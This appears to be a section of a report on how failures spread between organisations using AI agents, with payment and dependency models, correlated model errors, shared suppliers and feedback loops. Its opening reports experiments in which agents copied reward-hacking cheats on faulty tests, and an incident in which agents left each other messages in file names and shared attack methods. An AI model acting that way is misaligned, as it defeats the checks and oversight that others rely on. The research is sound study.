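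The gap between 44% and 2% does not measure copying alone. Vaid chose only the first cheater, and the other agents' exposure depended on what their neighbours did. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents also cheated without an example to follow, after seeing six honest teammates fail. The team experiments are better evidence that exposure causes cheating, because in many of them Vaid changed only what the agent saw.

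### What copying could mean for separate organisations

The experiments show that how an agent behaves alone poorly predicts how it behaves among other agents, which supports looking beyond separate checks. They do not show that cheating spreads from one firm to another, because the agents all worked for one experimenter under the same rule. Those in the large networks also ran on the same model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

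Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But choosing a resistant model may be difficult. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that agents built on small open models could induce cheating in stronger commercial ones. According to Vaid, it also found that an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. So the model that resists best in one setting may not do so in another.

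The habit of cheating did not last long. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. An agent that starts afresh with each customer would probably carry little of the habit from one to the next.

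Agents could copy cheating from another firm's agents only where they can see it succeed, possibly in public code repositories or online marketplaces. If a marketplace ranks sellers highly when they overstate their stock, other sellers' agents can see both the listing and its high rank, much as Vaid's agents saw the accepted cheat. Nobody appears to have tested whether copying spreads between firms this way, and marketplace agents may respond differently from coding agents.

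In one real case, the OpenAI models that entered Hugging Face's systems copied one another, though the copying stayed within one company. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes how the agents left one another messages in file names and used each other's methods of attack. One agent reasoned that it should continue because of "peers doing it". Anderson cautions that the strength of this influence is unclear, since an agent was unlikely to find the messages unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Hugging Face was harmed even though none of its own agents copied the behaviour. Copying among one organisation's agents can therefore harm another organisation, even if the second organisation's agents resist it.

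### Who can pay whom after a loss

For missing money, the mathematics is older and more exact. What a firm can pay depends on what others pay it, and debts can run in a circle. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, showed how to work out all the payments at once. They assume that a firm never pays more than it has, that its owners get nothing until it has paid its debts, and that a firm which cannot pay in full pays the same share of every debt. For each firm i, this gives:

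pᵢ = min(dᵢ, eᵢ + Σⱼ sⱼᵢpⱼ)

Here pᵢ is what firm i pays, dᵢ is what it owes, and eᵢ is the cash it has from outside the network. The sum is what it receives from the other firms, where pⱼ is the total firm j pays and sⱼᵢ is the share of that total that goes to firm i. Firm i pays everything it owes or everything it has, whichever is less.

Eisenberg and Noe proved that a set of payments satisfying all these equations always exists, and that under mild conditions there is only one. *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (2022), a later paper with the same main title as theirs, shows that there is only one even without those conditions if we assume that nobody pays when nobody has outside cash.

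To find the payments, we start by assuming that every firm pays in full. We then look for firms that cannot, work out what they can pay, and check whether this makes any others fall short. We repeat this until no new firm fails, which takes at most as many rounds as there are firms.

Suppose a wholesaler must pay a dairy €20,000 by Wednesday, but the wholesaler's AI agent has stopped. The dairy owes €30,000 in wages and €5,000 to its feed merchant. The merchant owes money to a mill, and the mill owes money to a haulier.

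| Firm | Own cash | Should receive | Owes | Can pay on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesaler | €0 within reach | – | €20,000 | €0 |
| Dairy | €15,000 | €20,000 | €35,000 | €15,000 |
| Feed merchant | €1,000 | €5,000 | €4,000 | €3,143 |
| Mill | €2,000 | €4,000 | €3,000 | €3,000 |

In the first round, only the wholesaler fails. The dairy fails in the second because it can pay only 15/35, or about 43%, of each debt. The merchant therefore gets €2,143 instead of €5,000 and fails in the third round. The mill receives less than it is owed but can still pay the haulier, so the failures stop. A firm that fails in a late round does so only because other firms failed first.

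The example also shows where the model fits agents badly. The model covers only firms that run out of cash, but the wholesaler has plenty of money that its agent isn't sending. An assessor who entered the wholesaler's true bank balance would find no failures, so to represent the outage, the assessor has to treat that cash as unavailable.

The model also has a single payment date, so money that arrives on Thursday counts as either paid or lost, even though the dairy's whole problem is the delay. In a 1999 draft of their paper (filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in Bleicher, 2010, *Meeting with Bloomberg LP*), Eisenberg and Noe describe adding more payment dates as the most difficult extension of their model. They consider it easier to rank some debts above others and settle the senior ones first. Many countries put wages first, in which case the dairy's staff would get all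 €15,000 and the feed merchant nothing.

Finally, the model divides the original loss without adding to it. The dairy's staff are short by €17,143, the feed merchant loses €2,000 and the mill loses €857, a total of €20,000. In reality, some staff might leave and the merchant might pay for a lawyer, which would add to the loss, so the total is better read as a minimum.

### Why a few firms matter most

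Most bank failures do not spread far. *Integrating granular data into a multilayer network* (2026) used real exposures between euro-area banks to simulate the default of individual banking groups. In most cases no other bank failed, but one default led to 43 more. An average across firms would hide that case, so it is more important to identify which firms have such an effect.

*Network Contagion Dynamics in European Banking* (2025) traces the modern theory of financial contagion to Allen and Gale, who showed in 2000 that a densely connected network withstands small losses better but can amplify large ones. Suppose a firm fails owing €12 million. If it borrowed everything from one bank with €2 million of capital, that bank fails. If it borrowed equally from twelve such banks, each loses €1 million and survives. But if the debt is €36 million, each bank loses €3 million and all twelve fail.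 A deployer that spreads its agent's business over many counterparties therefore reduces the harm from minor faults, but may increase the harm from a very large one.

Firms can also suffer losses without failing. *The Innovation Tax* (2026) notes that Battiston and colleagues introduced DebtRank in 2012 to measure each institution's importance to the system from its position in the network. DebtRank passes on losses even when the borrower does not default. If a bank has lent a borrower a sum equal to 20% of the bank's own capital, and the borrower loses half its capital, DebtRank counts a 10% loss of capital at the bank. The bank then passes a proportionate loss to its own lenders. DebtRank would therefore include distress that the Eisenberg and Noe model leaves out, although a lender may lose nothing if the weakened borrower recovers.

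### How a loss of service spreads

Organisations also rely on one another for services, and here a shortage of money may play no part. Haimes and Jiang published a model for this in 2001, in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*. They adapted the economist Wassily Leontief's description of an economy, in which each industry uses the products of others. The central quantity is inoperability, the share of its planned output that an organisation fails to deliver. An organisation with an inoperability of 0.2 delivers 80% of what it planned. The model is:

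q = Aq + c

The list q contains each organisation's total inoperability, c contains the direct losses from the original fault, and the table A shows how much each organisation depends on the others. If the bank depends 0.5 on a payment processor, the bank loses half a percentage point of service for every point the processor loses.

Suppose there are three organisations. The bank depends 0.5 on the processor. The processor depends 0.2 on the bank and 0.3 on a merchant platform, and the platform depends 0.4 on the processor. A faulty agent then directly costs the processor 20% of its service:

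- Bank: q₁ = 0.5q₂
- Processor: q₂ = 0.2q₁ + 0.3q₃ + 0.20
- Platform: q₃ = 0.4q₂

Substituting the first and third equations into the second gives q₂ = 0.10q₂ + 0.12q₂ + 0.20, so q₂ = 0.20/0.78. The processor loses 25.6% of its service, the bank 12.8% and the platform 10.3%. The processor loses more than the 20% caused by the original fault because 22% of any loss there comes back to it through its two partners.

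The same table of dependences shows how much it matters where the fault starts:

| Where the direct 20% loss occurs | Bank | Processor | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 22.6% | 5.1% | 2.1% |
| Processor | 12.8% | 25.6% | 10.3% |
| Platform | 3.8% | 7.7% | 23.1% |

An agent at the processor therefore deserves much more scrutiny than the same agent at the bank. The ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages, which are calculated from estimated dependences. If the bank's true dependence on the processor were 0.8, the bank's loss would be 22.2% rather than 12.8%, but the platform's would hardly change, at 11.1%.

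The original model describes whole industries. In *Risk Assessment and Management for National Interdependent Infrastructure and Economic Systems*, a presentation at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Haimes (2006) used it to estimate that closing two bridge-tunnels in Virginia would cost the local economy $110 million a year. Such studies measure how much industries depend on one another using national statistics on what they buy from each other. But purchases are a poor guide to how much a single firm depends on a supplier. A bank may spend very little on an agent that screens payments for fraud and still be unable to release a payment without it.

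The model is also unsuited to large failures. If the processor's agent stopped completely, the direct loss would be 100% and the equations would give a total loss of 128%, which is impossible. An assessor can cap the processor's loss at 100%, which leaves the bank with 50% and the platform with 40%. Haimes accepts that the linear model suits changes that are small compared with the whole economy. But an agent stopping altogether, as the wholesaler's did, is one of the simplest failures a deployer has to consider.

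### Where agents strain the assumptions

Both models treat the links between organisations as fixed, but agents can form new links as they work, for example by following a reference that another firm's agent supplies. They can also reroute transactions through different organisations. Suppose the platform's agent responds to the processor's trouble by sending many payments directly through the bank. The platform's dependence on the processor falls from 0.4 to 0.1, but it now has a direct dependence of 0.3 on the bank.

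Rerouting reduces the platform's loss from 10.3% to 6.1%. The platform's remaining direct dependence on the processor would alone cause a loss of about 2.4%. Most of the loss now comes through a link to the bank that was created that day, because the bank also needs the processor. The bank would have to handle the extra payments too, and the model sets no limit on the bank's capacity.

Haimes notes that the model doesn't account for substitution and recommends using it mainly where organisations have no important alternatives. This excludes much of what purchasing agents do, because their job is often to find another supplier. The model is a better fit for payment and control systems, where switching may require a contract and weeks of technical work.

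The basic inoperability model also doesn't show how long the effects take to spread, only the final state. In the three-organisation example, the effects are almost complete after four steps, with the processor's loss at 25.4% compared with a final 25.6%. If each step takes a day, staff have about four days to intervene. If agents pass the effects on within seconds, the damage could be nearly complete before anyone has read the first alert. A dynamic version of the model adds the speed at which each industry recovers, and Haimes uses it to compare repair plans. But an assessor can't assume that agents fail or recover at the same pace as the industries in those studies. Agents might do both faster, and a quick recovery could prevent most of the harm to the bank.

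A more serious gap is that inoperability measures missing output but not wrong output. The supplier that shipped 18 crates of coffee was working at full capacity, so this measure would miss its error. We could count each faulty order as missing, but only after somebody noticed the fault. The payment model has the same gap because it assumes that the debts in it are correct.

False figures, relayed instructions and copied behaviour therefore need a calculation more like the one used for infectious diseases. If each affected organisation passes a fault to 0.8 others on average, one fault reaches about five organisations in all, since 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. If the average is above one, the fault can keep spreading until few organisations are left to affect. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) proposes a threshold of this kind for agents that depend on one another, and argues that the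 threshold is determined by how they are connected.

Bisconti and colleagues suggest recording how long an error takes to reach half the agents in a network, but there is no measured average for agents in separate organisations. In Vaid's networks without warnings, cheating had reached an average of 30% of agents after three rounds, which is still less than half. Those numbers come from one model and one kind of task, so an assessor could not reasonably apply them to a bank and its suppliers.

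An assessor can still use the models to identify which organisations a fault could reach and which links deserve attention first, and can run them with high and low values to see whether the ranking changes. Without even rough values, the assessor can draw an arrow for each debt or service and follow the arrows outwards. Eisenberg and Noe call the set of firms that can be reached in this way a "risk orbit". It will usually include too many firms, given how few of the simulated bank defaults spread at all.

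### The data a deployer rarely has

In the table of dependences, each organisation's row shows how much it depends on others, and its column shows how much others depend on it. A deployer can fill in much of its row from its own contracts and past outages, but to fill in the column, which shows its spillovers, it needs information from its counterparties. Similarly, in the payment model, the wholesaler knows that it owes the dairy €20,000, but not that the dairy has €15,000 in the bank and wages due on Wednesday.

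At a minimum, a deployer would need to know how long each counterparty can manage without the deployer's payments or services, what alternatives the counterparty has, and which organisations it would then be unable to pay or supply. To trace false data and relayed instructions, the deployer would also need to know what happened to a message after it was sent, which only other firms' logs record. The deployer's own logs may also omit the links its agents form as they work.

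Researchers face similar obstacles. The simulation of euro-area bank defaults could use real exposures because supervisors already collect detailed data on banks. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (2026), which models how a compromised AI vendor could affect the banking system, relies on synthetic data instead. Its results can show how a failure might spread, but not how far it would spread among actual banks.

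Identifying the parties can be difficult when firms' records use different names for the same company. Bleicher recorded that the financial data company Bloomberg asked for open, common identifiers for firms and securities when it met the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2010 to discuss measuring systemic risk. Agents make identification harder, because a deployer may know which agent it dealt with but not which company was behind it.

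A deployer may also overlook links that outsiders would find obvious. Haimes describes an exercise in which about 60 experts listed the risks to industrial control systems, which run equipment such as pumps and power lines. The experts worked in four teams representing attackers, owners and operators, vendors, and policymakers. The teams' detailed lists overlapped by less than 10%. If the wholesaler's staff listed the affected firms without outside help, they would probably include the dairy, since they pay it, but they might never have heard of the feed merchant.

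## How shared models and suppliers make organisations fail together

A chain of debts connected the feed merchant to the wholesaler. Organisations with no such chain between them can still fail on the same day if they all depend on the same thing, such as a vendor whose agent they rent. The failure doesn't have to spread from one to the next, so a map of who owes or supplies whom would not show the danger.

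### Telling shared failures apart

People often confuse three kinds of shared failure that need different remedies. In a supplier failure, a vendor's service goes down, perhaps after a faulty update, and the payment agents of all 200 wholesalers that use it stop working. In a same-model error, the service runs normally, but every copy of the model misreads a new kind of invoice in the same way, so all 200 wholesalers pay the wrong amount. In a cross-model error, wholesalers that use models from different companies still make the same mistake, probably because the companies trained their models on similar data with similar methods.

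An investigator who has kept the inputs can tell these apart by repeating the task and changing one thing at a time:

1. Run the same model on a system that uses neither the supplier's servers nor its latest update. If the task now succeeds, the supplier failed.
2. If the mistake remains, give the same inputs to models from several other companies. If most of them get it right, it is a same-model error.
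3. If most of them repeat the mistake, ask a person who knows the job to do it from the same inputs. If the person gets it right, it is a cross-model error. If not, the inputs were probably false or ambiguous, and a better model might not have helped.

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so each step needs many runs. The first step may be the hardest, because a deployer usually can't run a commercial model on its own computers. The deployer can prepare by recording which model version its agent used for each action and by negotiating the right to return to the previous version.

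### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' own computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent Windows machines a new configuration file that caused a widespread outage (CrowdStrike, *Channel File 291 Incident*, 2024). No AI agent was involved, but a vendor of AI agents could cause an outage in the same way.

CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between two programs. The program that checked new files allowed for 21 input values, but the program that used the files on customers' machines received only 20. When the new file required the 21st value, the second program read past the end of its data and crashed the computer. CrowdStrike had no test for a file that required a specific value in the 21st field.

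Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the CrowdStrike update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Yet it halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies, according to TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*. Microsoft attributes the broad effects to CrowdStrike's customers, many of which ran critical services. An assessor measuring dependence by device count would have considered CrowdStrike unimportant. Similarly, a vendor could supply a tiny share of a country's AI agents and still handle most of one region's food payments.

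The crash happened separately on millions of machines, but it counts as a supplier failure because a machine that had not received the file would have kept working. Recovery took much longer than the fault. About 99% of the Windows machines running the software were back online by the evening of 29 July, ten days after the crash. That figure counts computers, so it doesn't measure how long any airline or hospital was disrupted.

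CrowdStrike has since arranged to release such files in stages, one group of customers at a time, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* (2024). If a vendor with 200 wholesalers updated ten of them first and waited a day, a crash would stop ten payment agents instead of 200. Staged release works less well when a new model version makes subtle mistakes, because a version that underpays some suppliers by 2% could reach all 200 wholesalers before anyone complained.

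### Why adding organisations does not remove the risk

Having many organisations makes a system safer only if they are unlikely to all fail at once, which depends on how closely their failures are related.

Suppose each of N organisations runs one agent, and each agent errs on a given day with probability p. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two agents. It measures how much more often they err together than they would by chance:

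P(both err) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

If p is 1% and r is 0.3, the probability that two given agents both err on the same day is about 0.31%. So on a day when one agent errs, any other agent has about a 31% chance of erring too, compared with 1% if they were independent.

To find how much the failed share varies from day to day, we add the variances of the N agents, which are p(1 − p) each, and the covariances of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs, which are r·p(1 − p) each. Since the failed share is the total divided by N, we divide by N²:

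Variance = [N·p(1 − p) + N(N − 1)·r·p(1 − p)] / N² = p(1 − p)[r + (1 − r)/N]

As N grows, (1 − r)/N shrinks towards zero, but r stays the same. The table gives the standard deviation of the failed share (the square root of the variance) when p is 1%. The last column gives N/(1 + (N − 1)r), the number of independent agents whose failed share would vary as much.

| Agents | If errors are independent | If r = 0.3 | Equivalent number of independent agents |
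|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 points | 6.1 points | 2.7 |
| 100 | 1.0 points | 5.5 points | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 points | 5.5 points | 3.3 |

A hundred organisations therefore spread the risk about as well as three independent ones, and adding another 900 makes almost no difference. The risk falls only if the new organisations use models or suppliers different enough to lower the average correlation.

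Correlation bunches failures together but doesn't change their total number over the years, because on average 1% of agents fail in every case. The dairy could probably manage if one customer paid late each month, but not if all of them paid late in the same week.

The standard deviation is also a poor guide to the worst day. Suppose 100 agents each fail on about 1% of days (p = 1%). If they all get the same result on 30% of days and err independently on the others, all 100 fail together on 0.3% of days, or about once a year. If instead 31 agents, chosen at random each time, fail together on 3.2% of days and none fail otherwise, they never all fail together. In both cases r is about 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 5.5 points. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that, for three or more models, pairwise correlations are not enough to determine how often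 all of them fail, so an assessor has to estimate that separately.

### A floor under the worst losses

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, written by two Federal Reserve economists, reaches a matching result for agents that share a model. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* measures risk by expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst cases, for example the worst 5% of periods. As the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall per agent approaches a floor:

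Floor = M·q/(1 − τ) + μ

Here q is the probability of a shock that hits every agent at once, such as a bad model update, and M is the harm it does to each. The average harm from each agent's separate mistakes is μ. If we look at the worst 5% of periods, τ is 0.95.

In the monograph's example, a shared shock occurs in 3% of periods (q) and causes a loss of 1 unit (M), while the agents' separate mistakes cause an average loss of 0.15 per period (μ). Of the worst five periods in every hundred, three contain the shock and have losses of 1.15 each, while the other two have losses of 0.15 each. The average loss over these five periods, called the expected shortfall, is 0.75. The expected loss over all periods is 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.18. Without the shared shock, the expected shortfall would fall to 0.15 as agents were added, because their separate mistakes would average out.

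The proof assumes that the shock's average effect per agent is the same however many agents there are, that the agents' other mistakes are independent, and that the shock is no more likely than the tail being measured (here, at most 5%). These assumptions fit a vendor updating all its customers at once, but they fit an error shared by agents using the same model less well, because a new kind of invoice might reach different wholesalers on different days.

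In the monograph's simulation, a single agent needed a buffer of $2,245 to cover all but the worst 1% of outcomes. With 256 agents, the buffer per agent was $153 if they were independent and $782 if they shared a model. The parameters are illustrative, so the fivefold difference is not an estimate for any real group of firms. The probability of a shared shock is also the hardest number to estimate, since a firm may have seen one such event or none.

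### How often different models make the same mistake

The closest evidence for the value of r in the formula comes from tests that give many models the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and four choices per question, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if picking at random. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten choices, the figures were 42% and 13%.

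Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are plausible enough that people tend to choose them too. A fairer comparison would be with the clerks an agent replaces. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett which found that language models' responses to creative tasks were much more alike than people's, but creative tasks are very different from paying invoices.

Models from the same company agreed more often on their mistakes, by about 2 percentage points on one leaderboard and 7 on the other. The more accurate two models were, the more their remaining mistakes coincided, even when the models came from different companies. Firms that each switch to a better model may therefore fail less often but have a larger share of their failures in common.

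Tests of newer models have found correlations at or above the 0.3 in the example. Chen tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found an average of 0.46 on a mixture of subjects and 0.38 on harder questions. Models from the same family were only slightly more correlated than models from different families. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports much higher correlations, 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These figures are probably higher partly because of how error was measured, by subtracting the actual outcome from each forecast. On this measure, two forecasters who answer 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors, even if they have nothing else in common.

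Chen also gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and every model failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations had predicted about 2%. Seventeen is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong. But *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar result in a different task. Nine models judged the same items, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of them. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

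Fewer studies have tested agents. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had agents bet against one another on the answers to questions. The errors of agents running on the same model had a correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.40 for agents running on different models. Ten copies of one model therefore provided about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters, and groups of 5 to 40 copies were about as accurate as a single agent. Much of the correlation came from a late stage of training, in which developers teach a model to give the answers people prefer. In one model, this stage raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80. Most of the models were small, and the questions were about popular misconceptions, which might have made shared mistakes more common.

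Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded sensibly to a gap between an asset's price and its true value, and compared the rest. The remaining parts were more correlated among more capable models, but sharing a provider made no significant difference. Adding more such models could not reduce the variance of their average below about half that of a single model.

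Acting alike is not always harmful. In a simulated market, the models studied by Ross and colleagues brought prices closer to the true value when they had accurate information, but drove prices away from it when they all read the same false commentary. If a model correctly detects a new kind of payment fraud, it is good that 200 wholesalers use it, but they would also share its mistakes, which is the objection to shared models.

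*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) helps to separate errors shared by copies of one model from errors shared by different models. It tested several models in a cooperative card game where they had to predict what a teammate would do. Some situations were hard for every model, so different models failed together. Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 failed together 1.66 times as often as this shared difficulty and their accuracy would predict, while copies of two smaller models did not show this excess. Mixing models removed the extra failures but not those due to shared difficulty. When four different Claude models read the same record of the game, they jointly misread a teammate 7.5% of the time, compared with 9.0% for copies of Opus.

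These tests show that models from different companies do not make independent errors. But an assessor should not put 0.4 into the variance formula for 200 payment agents, because in most of the tests all the models answered the same difficult questions, whereas each wholesaler's agent reads different invoices. Nobody appears to have measured the correlation between agents at separate firms, which could be much lower on an ordinary day and much higher on the day a tax authority changes the format of every invoice.

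Shared mistakes can harm outsiders even if no single firm notices a problem. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. Each firm ranked the applicants with a randomly chosen language model, and about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' choices had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of these applicants were presumably poor matches that any recruiter would have rejected, so error doesn't explain the whole difference. But applicants whom the models wrongly rejected could not escape the mistake by applying elsewhere.

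### Second suppliers

A second supplier reduces the risk of an outage, but by less if the two suppliers tend to fail together. If each is unavailable on 1% of days and their failures are independent, both are unavailable on 0.01% of days. If their failures have a correlation of 0.3, both are unavailable on 0.31% of days. The second supplier still prevents more than two-thirds of the outages, but a firm that assumed independence would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of about 30.

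Suppliers tend to fail together when they depend on the same model or infrastructure further up the chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how large cloud companies supply general models that others build into specialised products. A company that knows about a model's risks often doesn't share that knowledge, sometimes because it is commercially confidential. A wholesaler could therefore rent agents from two vendors without learning that both use the same model in the same data centre. This is unlikely to be rare, since British financial firms report relying heavily on three cloud providers.

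Kim and colleagues found two models that may have a common origin. A model from Google and one from the software company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of questions, and on those questions they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. A buyer can check two vendors' agents in the same way, by giving both a set of difficult test invoices and comparing their mistakes. Near-identical mistakes would be strong evidence of a common origin. Agents that make different mistakes could still run on the same cloud, so the buyer should also ask where each service runs.

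Cost is a serious objection for a single firm. A standby contract would cost €20,000 a year, but the wholesaler and its suppliers together stood to lose only about €15,330 in an average year from payment outages, so the contract would cost more than it saved even if it prevented every outage. The losses may be much larger when one vendor serves 200 wholesalers, because a supplier that several customers fail to pay at once may lose far more than several times what it would lose if one customer failed to pay. No single wholesaler's budget would include that extra loss.

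Switching suppliers can also create a new common dependency. If all 200 wholesalers name the same second supplier and move to it on the same morning, it may not be able to serve them all. A standby contract should specify how much capacity the firm can count on when the supplier's other customers need it too.

### Mixed models

Organisations can reduce same-model errors by using different models from one another. To extend the example from *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, suppose half the agents move to a second model with its own independent 3% chance of a shock. The average loss in the worst 5% of periods falls only from 0.75 to 0.66. With four models, it falls to 0.43.

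With two models, all the agents fail together in 0.09% of periods, down from 3% with one. But the chance that at least half fail rises from 3% to 5.9%, because either model can go wrong. Two models are therefore much safer if the region's banks can lend enough to cover half the missing payments but not all of them. If the banks can't cover even half, two models nearly double the chance of a failure the banks can't cover, and the region would need more models or a better fallback.

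A deployer can also use a second model inside its own organisation, to check the first. If the models have error rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both make the error is:

p₁p₂ + r·√[p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)]

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to cases in which two models accept the same false claim. The study tested 15 models by reading their internal activity as well as their answers. With one method of reading internal activity, choosing the second model from a different family reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

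The formula also shows how lower accuracy can cancel the benefit of using a different model. If two models each err 10% of the time with a correlation of 0.36, they err together 4.2% of the time. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family, with a correlation of 0.26, would reduce this to 3.3%. But if the replacement errs 15% of the time at that same correlation, the figure rises to 4.3%. A firm may therefore reasonably prefer a second copy of a very good model to a different but weaker one, and if every firm reasons this way, they all end up with the same model. Begin and colleagues note that Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in 2021 that such convergence on one algorithm can make decisions worse overall.

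Choosing models by their measured differences works better than choosing by company name. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models' responses to open-ended questions. They measured how much better two models' responses compressed together than separately, which indicates how much structure the texts share. When models voted in groups of five, groups chosen for their differences gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other equally capable groups. The method needs no answer key, so a buyer could use it on vendors that disclose nothing. However, the gain is modest, and the researchers did not test agents that use tools.

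Using different models would not remove every shared risk, even if the models' errors were independent. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* shows that agents on separate models can still fail together if they rely more on one another's behaviour in a crisis than in normal times. The monograph presents this increased reliance as a conjecture that no experiment has yet tested.

### Tested fallbacks

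A fallback reduces the harm from a shared failure, but not its likelihood. In the formula for the floor, it lowers M. If fallbacks halved the harm of the shared shock, the floor would fall from 0.75 to 0.45, nearly as far as with four independent models. Fallbacks also work whatever the cause of a supplier's failure, so the deployer doesn't need to know which cloud its vendor uses.

The most independent fallback for an AI agent is often a simple one, such as a clerk with a list of payees and access to the bank. But a clerk is slower and, at five minutes per payment, can pay only about 90 of the wholesaler's 300 suppliers in a working day. The wholesaler should therefore decide in advance which suppliers to pay first.

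An untested fallback may depend on the same systems as the agent. The list of payees could be stored in the vendor's system, or the clerk might log in through a service that has also stopped. The wholesaler can check by switching the agent off for a morning and having staff make the day's payments. This takes some staff time and may delay a few payments, but it keeps staff practised at a job they no longer do every day.

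Fallbacks work much less well when an agent acts wrongly than when it stops. When an agent stops, staff know they have to take over, but an agent that misreads invoices may keep making wrong payments for days. A second language model might misread the invoices too. A fixed rule that holds any payment more than 20% above a supplier's usual amount would catch some of these errors without relying on a model, though it would miss smaller ones and delay some correct payments.

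No fallback can recover money that has gone irrevocably to the wrong account. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* argues that only prevention, or reducing the number of agents exposed to the same shock, can lower the minimum amount of such irreversible harm. It assumes that checks happen too late to stop the action. Having a person approve a payment before it is sent is a form of prevention, so the wholesaler could let its agent pay familiar suppliers without approval and require a person's signature for any new account.

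## How agents affect one another through markets and physical infrastructure

Organisations can affect one another through a market even if they have no debts between them and no supplier in common. For example, when one firm's agent sells a bond, the sale can lower the value of the same bond held by another firm.

The same can happen through anything that many organisations share. When a public booking service slows down, agents that resend unanswered requests make it slower for everybody. A bank can lose deposits quickly if many customers' agents move money to whichever bank pays the most interest. Agents that charge electric cars in the cheapest hour can overload a street's transformer.

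These effects are largest when agents of separate organisations do the same thing at about the same time without any agreement, which is called correlated action. Shared models, a common rule or the same news can cause it. People do it too. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that many hedge funds use borrowed money to follow similar strategies in government bonds, and that they probably helped to push up French borrowing costs in 2026 when they cut their positions.

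### A sale that causes more sales

Suppose fifty pension funds hold the same shares, and each lets an agent manage them under a rule that limits risk. When prices swing more, the agent holds less. If the fund is comfortable with annual volatility of 16% and the measured figure rises to 20%, the agent cuts its holding to 16/20, or 80%, of what it was. The rule is sensible for any one fund, but together the funds can produce a loop:

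1. An outside investor sells, and the price falls by 1%.
2. The fall raises measured volatility, so the fifty agents sell shares worth €50 million in total.
3. Every €100 million of sales lowers the price by 1%, so the price falls by another 0.5%.
4. The agents respond to this second fall by selling €25 million more, which lowers the price by 0.25%, and so on.

The falls add up to 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + …, which approaches 2%. The agents have doubled the original fall even though each has worked as intended.

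Kohli (2026) gives the general formula in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*. If each fall causes another κ times as large, a first fall of size F leads to a total fall of F/(1 − κ). Here κ is the agents' reaction to a fall multiplied by the effect of their sales on the price, and is 0.5 in the example. Kohli notes that before the crash of October 1987, investors managed $60–90 billion of American shares under trading formulas that triggered sales as the market fell.

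### The self-exciting model

We can count actions in the same way as price falls. In a self-exciting event model, which the statistician Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971, every action makes further actions more likely for a while. The rate of actions at time t is:

R(t) = b + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

Here b is the rate of actions caused by outside events such as news. The sum runs over all past actions, and φ (phi) is how much an action at time tᵢ still raises the rate. Adding up φ over all later times gives n, the average number of further actions that each action directly triggers.

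If an outside shock causes one action, and each action triggers n others on average, then the average total number of actions is 1 + n + n² + … = 1/(1 − n) when n is below 1. When n is 1 or more, the chain may not stop until the sellers run out, buyers arrive or somebody closes the market.

| n | Average total actions from one shock | Standard deviation of the total | Share of the average total reached in five rounds |
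|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.6 | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 97% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 41% |

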